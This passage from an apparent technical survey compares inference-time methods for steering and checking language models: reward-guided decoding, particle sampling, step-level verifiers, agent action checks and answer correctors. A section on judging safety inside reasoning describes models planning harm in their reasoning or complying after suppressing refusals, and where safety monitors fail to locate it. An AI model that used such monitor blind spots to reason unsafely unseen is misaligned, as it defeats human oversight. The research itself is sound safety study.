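Later work also scores next tokens directly. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that scores every possible next token in one pass, and *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies GenARM's form of reward to models that also take images as input. *SyRuP* (2026), which steers a model towards following its operator's instructions, considers only tokens that are already plausible under the model, so a mistaken high score can't force in a word that makes no sense.

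### Choosing the length and number of blocks

Quamar and colleagues compared blockwise selection with best-of-30 at the same computing budget, on eight models and four datasets. They sampled more candidates for early blocks than for later ones. For example, a schedule of 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for a four-block response uses the same budget as three per block. Blockwise selection with more early candidates had a higher win rate against unsteered text than best-of-30 did in 31 of the 32 comparisons.

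Candidates' scores vary most in the first block, with variance falling by nearly 46% by the second block and by more than 75% by the fourth. But early scores are also the least reliable predictors of the final reward, so extra candidates in early blocks help only if the scorer can rank openings. The benefit over best-of-N also depended on how candidates were distributed across blocks. For one model, blockwise selection with the same number of candidates at each block scored 0.20 on harmlessness and 0.29 on mathematics, slightly below best-of-N's 0.21 and 0.31.

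Other researchers have used blocks to balance several goals. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, train a value function V_g for each goal g. Their method, RMOD, looks for the steered model that does best under the least favourable weights w:

maximise over p′, minimise over w:  λ · Σ w_g · V_g − drift

In practice, RMOD samples K blocks from the model, shifts weight towards the lowest-scoring goal, and keeps the block with the highest weighted score. Suppose one block scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. Equal weights would favour the first block, which averages 0.60 against 0.55. RMOD moves the weight to safety, the lower score in both blocks, and so keeps the second.

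With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD improved on the original model's worse score in 59.1% of cases, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. Block length had a clearer effect. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, win rates fell as block length increased from 16 to 64 to 256 tokens. On a broader set of instructions, the gains were largest at 16 and 32 tokens and smaller at 4 and 8. Son and colleagues suggest that very short blocks differ too little for the value function to rank them accurately.

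Mudgal and colleagues preferred longer blocks, but they compared rewards at equal drift, while Son and colleagues held K fixed and let drift vary. Halving the block length doubles the number of choices, which doubles the limit on drift. For RMOD with 16-token blocks, that limit was 27.7. Mudgal and colleagues considered only drift values below 10, because steered models overfit to the reward beyond that point. Some of the gain from short blocks may therefore come with extra drift, which the win rate doesn't measure.

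The best block length also depends on the length of the response. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens for mathematical reasoning and found that 4,096 worked best. These blocks are much longer than RMOD's 16 tokens, but the steered responses averaged 11,219 tokens, so each contained only about three blocks.

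### Keeping several partial responses

Blockwise selection keeps one continuation and discards the others, so a single wrong score can remove the best path for good. Sequential Monte Carlo sampling reduces this risk by developing many partial responses, called particles, side by side. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out a simple version:

1. The model extends every particle.
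2. Each particle receives the weight V(new prefix) / V(old prefix), which is above 1 if its prospects have improved.
3. The system draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights. Strong particles tend to be copied and weak ones tend to disappear.

If four particles have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, their chances of being picked on each draw are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. After four draws, the strongest has two copies on average. Each of the two weakest still has a 41% chance of surviving, whereas blockwise selection would have dropped it.

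The ratios cancel when multiplied over a whole response, leaving only the final reward. Errors in the prefix scores therefore don't change which responses the method favours if there are enough particles, but with few particles they can still eliminate good responses early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes such losses to overconfident reward models, and proposes preserving variety among the particles and looking further ahead. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that applies to all methods of this kind in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, so more computation can't remove every difficulty.

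In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to blocks, with 16 particles. They use 64-token blocks for code, which a program can test in small pieces, and 512-token blocks for mathematics and science, where a reward model needs to see more of the reasoning to score it. They redraw the particles only when a few hold most of the weight. If this leaves copies of a low-scoring particle, the model proposes a different last block for each copy. They decide whether to accept the change by sampling two short continuations of each version. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

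| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary response | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with lookahead | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |

The last two rows use the same rewards, so the difference between them is good evidence that looking ahead helps. The comparison with best-of-N is weaker evidence. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues took the best-of-N figures from earlier work. In their own test with larger budgets, best-of-N ranked programs by the model's probability alone, while a reward that included the results of running code guided the particles. Best-of-N with the same reward might have closed much of the gap.

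### When to use each unit

The quality of the prefix score matters most. A developer who has only a reward model for finished responses should start with best-of-N, the only one of these methods that uses the model just to score finished responses, as it was trained to do. Blockwise selection needs a scorer that can rank partial responses at a few points. Tokenwise steering needs useful scores at every position, which in practice requires a model built for the purpose, such as GenARM's.

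A scorer may also lose accuracy when it is used with a different language model. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as best-of-N. Wang and colleagues trained a value model on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It improved on a simple majority vote by 6 points with that model but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one, although the sampling budgets also differed.

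The sampling budget can rule out some options. Tokenwise steering generates only one response, so it suits an operator who lacks the compute to draw several samples from a large model. Blockwise selection with K candidates generates about as much text as best-of-N with N = K. At four or eight samples, blockwise selection usually makes better use of the budget if the scorer is sound. With dozens of samples, best-of-N becomes competitive and avoids the risk of bad prefix scores.

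When a user is waiting, the choice of method depends partly on how much delay is tolerable. Tokenwise steering can release each token as soon as it is chosen, and blockwise selection can release text after every M tokens. Best-of-N shows nothing until all N responses are complete. Sequential Monte Carlo has the same drawback, because any particle may be discarded before generation ends.

Developers can test a prefix scorer before choosing a unit. They cut a sample of responses at the planned block boundaries, have the model write several endings for each prefix, and compare the average final reward with the scorer's prediction. If the scorer ranks prefixes well at 200 tokens but poorly at 20, the blocks should be closer to 200 tokens long.

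## How often to check a chain of reasoning

When a language model works through a problem in writing, many of its intermediate statements are right or wrong on their own, and later statements rely on them. An overseer can therefore look for mistakes before the model reaches an answer. Developers have to choose both a label unit and a checking unit, but much of the research compares only label units, so its results don't establish how often to check.

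### Scoring answers and scoring steps

An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A process reward model learns from a label on every reasoning step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, give the usual loss for a solution of T steps:

loss = (1/T′) · Σₜ BCE(zₜ, r(question, steps 1 to t)),  summed over t = 1, …, T′

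Here zₜ is 1 if step t is correct, and T′ is the position of the first incorrect step, or T if there is none. Training excludes everything after T′, on the assumption that steps following a mistake are also wrong. Lee and colleagues rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, so a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.3.

In best-of-N, a process reward model's labels apply to individual steps, but the system still chooses among whole responses. The same model can also score an unfinished solution, so it is suitable for checks during generation.

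Both kinds of reward model come in two forms. A discriminative model outputs a score directly. A generative model first writes a critique, and its score is the probability that the critique ends in "Yes, the solution is correct", averaged over several critiques.

### Where step labels come from

People can label the steps by hand. *Athena* (2025) describes PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues, as the first open dataset of such labels. It also says that this labelling is hard to scale because it takes time and skill. Labelling 1,860 steps of advanced mathematics for the benchmark *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step.

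Monte Carlo labelling uses sampling instead of an annotator. A model writes several endings from each step, and the share that reach the known answer becomes the step's label. If six of eight endings succeed, the step gets 0.75. The label estimates the value function, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Pandit and colleagues object that the label measures whether a step could still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step that the model usually notices and repairs would get a high label.

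A strong language model can also label the steps, which is cheaper but adds its own mistakes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model to score steps from outcome labels, without any step labels. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this model had the highest average best-of-N accuracy of the process reward models compared.

### Do step labels beat answer labels?

Two early studies reached different conclusions, but both can be true because they tested different uses of feedback. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained models to solve problems and found that feedback on answers gave about the same final accuracy as feedback on steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used reward models to choose among finished solutions to mathematics problems and found that step labels worked better than answer labels.

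Lee and colleagues compared all four types of reward model for choosing among solutions, starting from the same base models. On mathematics, with human step labels from PRM800K, they confirmed that discriminative process models did better than discriminative outcome models. Generative models did better than discriminative ones, and the generative outcome model was slightly ahead of the generative process model.

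The models ranked differently when trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The generative outcome model came first, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative process model fell behind. This pattern held for solutions from five language models.

Some of this gap comes from the assumption that nothing after a mistake can be right. In ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of cases contain a wrong step but end in the correct answer. Process reward models did particularly badly at recognising these answers as correct. A user who needs only the number loses a good answer this way, but a reader checking a proof would want the model to reject the flawed solution.

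Long solutions are also a problem for step scores, because a single mistaken low score is enough to rule out a good solution. But the evidence for this is uneven. Across subjects, Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps with each model's improvement over majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative process model but practically zero (−0.06) for the discriminative one.

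The training data also differed. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the step labels for MMLU-Pro, and when Lee and colleagues deliberately added errors to the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative process model became much worse. For the generative models, they kept only critiques that agreed with the labels, which left 171,780 training examples for the outcome model but 94,156 for the process model, with long solutions especially scarce. The result is therefore good evidence against the kind of step labels that developers can afford outside mathematics, but weaker evidence against using steps as the unit to check.

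*ContextPRM* (2025) describes a process reward model trained to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, instead of whether the step is correct in isolation. It reports consistent gains over majority voting in non-mathematical subjects.

### Can a verifier find the wrong step?

A reward model or language model that checks reasoning is often called a verifier. It must locate the mistake to stop a solution at the right moment, and *Hard2Verify* tests this ability on difficult problems. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer 80 recent olympiad questions, most of which ask for a proof. Specialists then labelled every step in 200 of the responses, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier one or lacked sufficient justification. They labelled 42% of the steps as wrong.

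The table gives each verifier's balanced F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The verdict on a whole solution is "wrong" if the verifier rejects any step.

| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
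| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All five verifiers did better at judging whole solutions than at finding the first wrong step, because a verifier can flag a step other than the first error and still be right that the solution fails. Being right in this way doesn't help a system that has to stop or branch at the mistake. The fourth verifier in the table, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench, so its success on those easier problems did not carry over.

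Weak verifiers failed by approving nearly everything. Llama 3.3's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Running such a verifier more often would add computation but almost no protection. More reasoning per check did help. gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several quick checks did not meaningfully improve the smaller gpt-oss-20B's score. These verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well score higher, but the benchmark is still a useful test before relying on a verifier to check single steps.

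### VG-Search: varying the interval between checks

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied the checking unit directly in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. Their method, Variable Granularity Search (VG-Search), has parameters for the number of reasoning steps between checks (g), the number of partial solutions it keeps (the beam width, B₁), and the number of alternatives it tries for each partial solution (the branching factor, B₂).

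1. The language model (the generator) writes B₁ × B₂ opening steps.
2. The verifier scores all the candidates, and the system keeps the best B₁.
3. The generator extends each survivor by g − 1 steps, without branching.
4. It then writes B₂ alternative versions of the next step for each survivor.
5. The system returns to the second stage and repeats until the solutions are complete.

When g = 1, the third stage disappears and the method becomes beam search, which resembles blockwise selection but keeps several partial solutions instead of one. Chen and colleagues treat best-of-N as the opposite extreme, where g equals the length of the whole solution.

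In VG-Search with g = 3, the four branches of one survivor share their first two steps and differ only in the third, so the verifier is not choosing among separate blocks of three steps. If a shared step contains a mistake, the verifier can avoid it only by choosing a branch from a different survivor.

The computing cost, in arithmetic operations, is

C = 2 · B₁ · (L/g) · [ T · (g − 1 + B₂) · P_g + α · B₂ · P_v ]

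L is the number of steps in a solution and T is the average number of tokens per step. P_g and P_v are the parameter counts of the generator and the verifier, and α scales the compute for one verifier call. The factor L/g is the number of rounds. In each round, every survivor requires g − 1 steps of extension, B₂ steps of branching and B₂ verifier calls.

With four branches, each survivor requires (g − 1 + 4)/g generated steps and 4/g verifier calls per step of progress. At g = 1, both numbers are 4. At g = 3, they are 6/3 = 2 and 4/3, so generation halves and verification falls to a third. The next table applies these formulas to 16 survivors and 12-step solutions.

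| Method | Rounds | Steps generated | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 (beam search) | 12 | 768 | 768 |
| g = 2 | 6 | 480 | 384 |
| g = 3 | 4 | 384 | 256 |
| g = 4 | 3 | 336 | 192 |
| g = 12 | 1 | 240 | 64 |
| Actual best-of-64 | 1 | 768 | 64 |

The last two rows show that the match with best-of-N is only approximate. At full length, the formula counts 16 long solutions with four endings each, whereas best-of-64 writes 64 complete solutions. The table also shows that a larger g reduces branching as well as checking, so changing g doesn't isolate the effect of checking less often.

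Chen and colleagues set α to 1, the compute needed to process a single token, although a verifier has to read the entire new step. Generation therefore accounts for most of their total compute. With a more realistic α, the saving from a larger g would probably look bigger, since verification compute falls faster than generation compute as g increases.

### What VG-Search found

The experiments used three pairs of models on MATH-500 and on 90 problems from AIME, a harder American competition.

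| Generator | Verifier | Best interval on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (strong) | Skywork-o1, 1.5B | g = 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (medium) | Skywork-o1, 7B | g = 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, not specialised in mathematics (weak) | Skywork-o1, 1.5B | g = 1 |

The strong generator's highest accuracy was about 4 points higher with a check every three steps (g = 3) than with a check after every step (g = 1). Presumably, the strong generator could write several sound steps in a row, while the weak one needed correction after each. At very low budgets, checking every step was often the safer choice for all the generators.

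Chen and colleagues also studied how to allocate a fixed compute budget. With the strong generator, the 7-billion-parameter verifier at g = 2 outperformed the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier at g = 1 when the budget was high, but did worse when it was low. Adding more branches at each check helped little. A developer with ample compute would therefore do better to use a stronger verifier and run it less often.

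The effect of difficulty is less clear. Within MATH-500, the hardest problems often needed a check every one or two steps to keep accuracy within 5% of its level at g = 1. On AIME, which is harder still, all three pairs tended to do better with sparser checks at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step scores may be less useful there. The *Hard2Verify* results make this plausible, because checking more often doesn't help if the verifier can't recognise mistakes in hard mathematics.

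Finally, Chen and colleagues let the interval depend on the difficulty of the problem and the number of samples. For each combination, they chose the g that gave the highest accuracy on 250 separate problems, then tested these choices on MATH-500. DVTS in the table is a variant of beam search that explores more diverse solutions.

| Samples per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Tuned g | Compute, compared with beam search |
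|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The saving in compute is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. The tuned version beat beam search by 0.8 to 3.1 points, but it beat DVTS by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, or roughly two to five problems in 500. It also relied on the dataset's difficulty levels, which an operator would have to estimate for real requests.

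All the generators were small, and all the tasks were math problems with short answers that a program can check. The intervals are therefore a poor guide for a large reasoning model or for legal and medical questions. The method still applies, which is to test several intervals with the actual generator and verifier before choosing one.

### Where a step ends

Chen and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, counted the text up to each blank line as one step. A blank line is easy to detect, but one model may put three deductions in a paragraph where another separates them. With one process reward model, more than half of the score changes over two steps were below 1% of the score range, so many of the checks added almost no information. Such checks may still be useful, since a verifier might find nothing for ten steps and then catch a serious error, but the small changes suggest that the steps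 were often too short to be worth judging separately.

For example, a model has to say when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and covers 150 km at 60 km/h. It writes three paragraphs:

> Let's work this out.
>
> 150 / 60 = 2.5 hours, and 2.5 hours after 14:10 is 16:40.
>
> So the train arrives at 16:40.

| Rule for ending a step | Steps in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line | Three: an announcement, two calculations together and a repetition | Depends on layout |
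| Model uncertainty | A new step wherever the model could easily have gone on differently, perhaps at "150" | Can miss confident mistakes |
| Meaning | Two: the travel time and the arrival time | Needs a reliable way to find the claims |

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, computed from the probabilities of the possible next tokens z:

Hₜ = −Σ p(z) · ln p(z)

The entropy H of the next-token distribution is 0.69 nats for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A system could start a new step whenever H exceeds a threshold, much as Yin and colleagues start a new segment where the next token is hard to predict. Such points are good places to branch, because the alternatives are likely to differ, but they are less obviously good places to check. H may be high where the model chooses between "So" and "Therefore", which doesn't matter, and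 low where it gets a multiplication wrong.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses units of meaning to train models. The model writes its reasoning in a fixed structure, from which a program extracts one claim for each predefined subtask. The program then compares each claim with a rule, a calculation or the output of a solver, and the reward is a weighted average of the results:

R = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ,  with weights that sum to 1

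The checks take little compute because no language model has to judge the steps. But someone must define the subtasks in advance, which is practical for a board game or a tax form but not for open-ended argument.

For an agent, a model that acts through tools, the natural step is one action, such as editing a file or running a test. This boundary has a practical meaning that a blank line lacks, because before the action runs, the system can still choose another one without having to undo anything.

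### Choosing which steps to check

VG-Search keeps g fixed throughout a problem, although some parts of a solution are riskier than others. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats verifier calls as the main use of compute and limits them. Fixed rules that need little compute first remove steps that break a known constraint. The system then uses its verifier calls at points with many possible continuations.

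*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) applies selective checking to agents that repair software. A 4-billion-parameter model scores the action the agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The paper tests this method with two agents on the 500 real programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified.

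| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Choose among three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Compare actions at every step, untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| Compare actions only after a low score, trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

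The selective method compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. Its checking unit, in this report's terms, is still one action, because the small model scores every proposal. The method saves work by generating and comparing alternatives less often. The cost figures also leave out the small model.

The gains are close to the variation between runs. MiniMax's gain of 1.7 points is about nine tasks, and the standard deviation without checks was 1.4 points. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the same 500 tasks. They did not tune it for DeepSeek, so the similar gain there is better evidence. The evidence that comparing at every step wastes money is stronger than the evidence that selective checks solve more tasks.

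Zou and colleagues offer a reason why more comparisons may not help. They trained the small model on clearly different actions by strong and weak agents, but in use it must choose among several proposals by one agent, and these may differ only slightly. The model can then replace a good action with a worse one.

The position of the checks may matter as much as their number. In preliminary single runs, MiniMax, acting as its own verifier, solved 75.0% of tasks when it compared actions at every fifth step, slightly fewer than with no checks. It solved 76.6% when it compared actions only in the closing phase, which covered 4% of steps.

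*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested agents that operate computers and websites, and regular checks looked better than a single check at the end. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, the agent completed 21.7% without a verifier, 23.4% with a check at the end and 24.3% with a check every five steps. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, the corresponding figures were 45.0%, 46.1% and 46.9%. The differences are small, but the paper gives a good reason to expect them. An agent may be unable to recover a file it has deleted, so a check at the end comes too late. An operator could reasonably check before every irreversible action and skip checks on reading and searching.

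### Judging safety inside the reasoning

Reasoning can also be unsafe, whether or not it is correct. A model may work out a harmful procedure in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, or raise concerns and then comply. Guardrails built for prompts and answers do worse on reasoning. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on *TRACE*, a benchmark of 1,993 prompts and 5,000 responses from four models, each response containing reasoning and an answer. Fourteen did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, for instance, had F1 scores of 88.4 on prompts, 83.6 on answers and 75.7 on reasoning.

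Locating the unsafe passage was much harder than judging the trace as a whole. The best guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 of 84.3 for its verdicts on reasoning, but only 14.9 when Wu and colleagues compared the words it cited as evidence with the annotated passages. A correct verdict on a whole trace therefore doesn't show that a guardrail could stop at the right step.

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces in which open models at least partly complied with harmful requests. They gave each sentence one of 16 labels for its role, such as suppressing a refusal, inventing an innocent motive for the user or supplying harmful details. Linear probes on the models' hidden states separated harmful from safe sentences with an F1 above 0.85, but their F1 was at most 0.50 when distinguishing the 16 roles. A small Llama model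 fine-tuned on the data reached 0.64.

Individual sentences are hard to judge partly because their meaning depends on context. "This activity is illegal" is a genuine warning if a refusal follows and an empty disclaimer if instructions follow, so a monitor that sees only that sentence can't tell which it is. Kakkar and colleagues' baselines judged each sentence separately and might do better if they were also given the preceding text.

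A step-level monitor may also get little warning. In 70% of the traces that carried out the harmful task, the five sentences before they began doing so contained neither a safety concern nor an attempt to justify complying. A monitor that relies on such signs would miss most of these cases, so a monitor has to recognise the harmful content itself.

A monitor can also use the reasoning to predict whether the answer will be safe. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) applied the same harmfulness classifiers to whole traces and to single paragraphs, predicting an unsafe answer if the classifier flagged any paragraph. They also tested a linear probe on hidden states. The table gives each method's F1 score for predicting safe answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests.

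| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Classifier, each paragraph | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| Probe on hidden states | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Changing the unit made almost no difference, while changing what the monitor reads added 15 to 19 points. The traces were only 500 tokens long, so smaller units might matter more in longer ones. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training the reasoning model further can make such predictions easier from both the text and the hidden states.

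*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, which is consistent with the advantage of hidden states. Checking the text more often can't recover reasoning that the model didn't write down.

Some systems still intervene at individual steps. *SFCoT* (2026) describes one that scores each thought by its words, its meaning and its compliance with a policy. The system halts generation if a thought is clearly unsafe. If the thought's safety is doubtful, the system writes several paraphrases of it and measures how much their scores vary.

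Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, use "unsafe" broadly, to include misreading the task, faulty logic and endless loops. Their monitor, an ordinary language model with detailed instructions, reads each step as it appears and interrupts at the first bad one. It located the first bad step with 92% accuracy and let about 98% of valid reasoning continue. These figures are far better than those for locating harmful passages in *TRACE*, but the tasks differ. A contradiction or repeated calculation is often visible in the text, whereas the harm in a sentence may depend on what the model does next.

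A monitor can respond to unsafe reasoning by substituting a safe action instead of stopping the model. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to mark each candidate action as it considers it. A classifier that read stretches of the reasoning was still too unreliable to deploy. A simpler monitor applied fixed rules to the marked actions, stored the safe ones, and substituted one if the model settled on an unsafe action. It found a safe alternative in more than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe action, and in the rest it made the agent do nothing.

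## Rewriting a token, a sentence or the whole response

A corrector replaces text, much as some monitors replace an unsafe action with a safe one instead of only blocking it. Its words enter the response, whereas a guardrail's verdict does not. If the corrector works on tokens or sentences, its words become part of the prefix from which the original model continues, so one changed word can alter everything that follows. A mistaken corrector can also put a false statement into a good answer that a mistaken guardrail would only have withheld.

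### One rewrite of the finished answer

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained correctors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to rewrite finished answers. Each training example has a prompt x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Open models wrote most of the originals. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised them to be more helpful, harmless and honest, and left good answers as they were. The corrector μ learns to make the corrected answer likely:

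loss = −E[ log μ(y_c | y_o, x) ],  averaged over the training examples

Before this stage, the corrector practises copying on examples whose "correction" is the original answer. This warm-up improved the final results.

The corrector needs only the original model's text, so it also works with models whose weights are private. The 7-billion-parameter corrector raised harmlessness by an average of 23.8% across 11 models, including GPT-4. But it lowered Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 6.6% on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions.

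Ji and colleagues argue that a small corrector is enough because improving an answer is easier than writing one. Lou and colleagues, who built Stream Aligner, object that this approach draws too little on what the original model knows. The corrector writes the final text alone, so its own ability limits how well it can answer a hard mathematics problem.

### Correcting a sentence and continuing from it

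Stream Aligner's training examples add the text that comes before the sentence in question. With s_o for the original sentence and s_c for its correction, the loss becomes

loss = −E[ log μ(s_c | s_o, x, prefix) ]

The instructions for the models that wrote the corrections were to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. In use, the system starts with an empty prefix and repeats a loop:

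1. The original model reads the prompt and the prefix and writes the next sentence.
2. The corrector reads the prompt, the prefix and the new sentence, then copies or rewrites the sentence.
3. The system adds the corrector's version to the prefix.
4. The loop ends when the corrector returns nothing or the prefix reaches its maximum length.

Suppose a user has £40 to feed 14 guests, and a pizza costs £9 and serves four. Three pizzas would feed only 12 people.

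| Round | The model writes | The corrector returns | Without a corrector, the model would have written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You need three pizzas. | You need four pizzas. | You need three pizzas. |
| 2 | They cost £36. | They cost £36. | They cost £27. |
| 3 | The other £4 will buy some lemonade. | The other £4 will buy some lemonade. | The other £13 will buy two bottles of wine. |

The corrector changed one word, and the original model generated the new price and advice itself. Aligner would have received the three sentences in the last column and would have had to rewrite them all, because changing only "three" to "four" would have made the answer contradict itself.

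Some early mistakes do no damage. In one of Stream Aligner's training examples, the model has to divide the base-12 number 1531 by 8 and find the remainder. It converts the number to 2,989 instead of 2,485, but both leave a remainder of 5.

### Stream Aligner's gains and their price

For questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, Lou and colleagues paired a 2-billion-parameter corrector with Llama2-70B-chat. GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with the original model's own answers to 700 prompts. The paper's "win rate" is a net figure:

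win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

The reported 41.2% gain in helpfulness therefore means that wins exceeded losses by 41.2 percentage points, not that the answers became 41.2% more helpful. For example, the corrected answers could have won 65% of comparisons and lost 23.8%.

Lou and colleagues also varied the number of correction rounds. In the "direct" version, the answer grows by one corrected sentence per round. In the "continue" version, corrections stop after the chosen number of rounds and the corrector writes the rest of the answer.

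| Rounds | Direct: helpfulness | Direct: harmlessness | Continue: helpfulness | Continue: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | −29.2 | 40.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 70.9 | −32.7 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 9.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 73.4 | −23.1 | 54.3 | −5.6 |
| 6 | 51.0 | −12.0 | 40.8 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 29.7 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 27.9 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 7.5 | 28.0 |

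The paper gives two maximums for helpfulness, 41.2% in its abstract and 76.1% in its results. Its table shows that helpfulness peaked at round 3, but the abstract uses the figure from round 7, where harmlessness reached its maximum of 36.0%. The results section quotes 76.1% beside 36.0%, although no single setting achieved both.

After round 3, helpfulness in the direct version fell steadily, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too long. They attribute the large swings, which are worst for harmlessness, to an unstable evaluation. The 36.0% directly follows a score of −12.0%, so it is a weak basis for choosing seven rounds. Stopping the corrections after three rounds and letting the corrector finish scored higher on both measures (46.4% and 50.0%), but one round later harmlessness was negative again.

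In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points, and a 70-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds. With the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, the 8-billion-parameter corrector added 11.3 points and a 2-billion-parameter one added 6.1. The continue version overtook the original model after one round, while the direct version needed four to six, presumably because a solution rarely reaches its answer in the first few sentences. Lou and colleagues suggest that a few key steps decide whether a solution succeeds.

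The comparison with Aligner on helpfulness and harmlessness is not a fair test. Lou and colleagues list Aligner's scores as 21.3% and 7.2%, exactly the figures Ji and colleagues had published for their 2-billion-parameter corrector with the same Llama model on HarmfulQA. Stream Aligner's test prompts came from other datasets, so Lou and colleagues almost certainly did not rerun Aligner on those prompts. Stream Aligner might well have won a proper comparison too, since the small Aligner had scored only 17.8% and 5.5% on BeaverTails, which Lou and colleagues name as a source of their test prompts. But Stream Aligner's scores come from the most favourable of several rounds, and GPT-4, the judge, had also helped to write the corrections in Stream Aligner's training data.

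The mathematics comparison is better evidence, because Lou and colleagues trained and ran Aligner themselves on the same task. A 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner performed about as well there as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner. This result supports their main argument that continuing from a corrected sentence draws on the original model's ability.

### Replacing one token

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese company StepFun in which a person makes the corrections. The annotator reads a response up to the first unsuitable token, then picks one of the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types a replacement. The system discards everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected prefix. The annotator repeats this until the response is good enough to use as training data.

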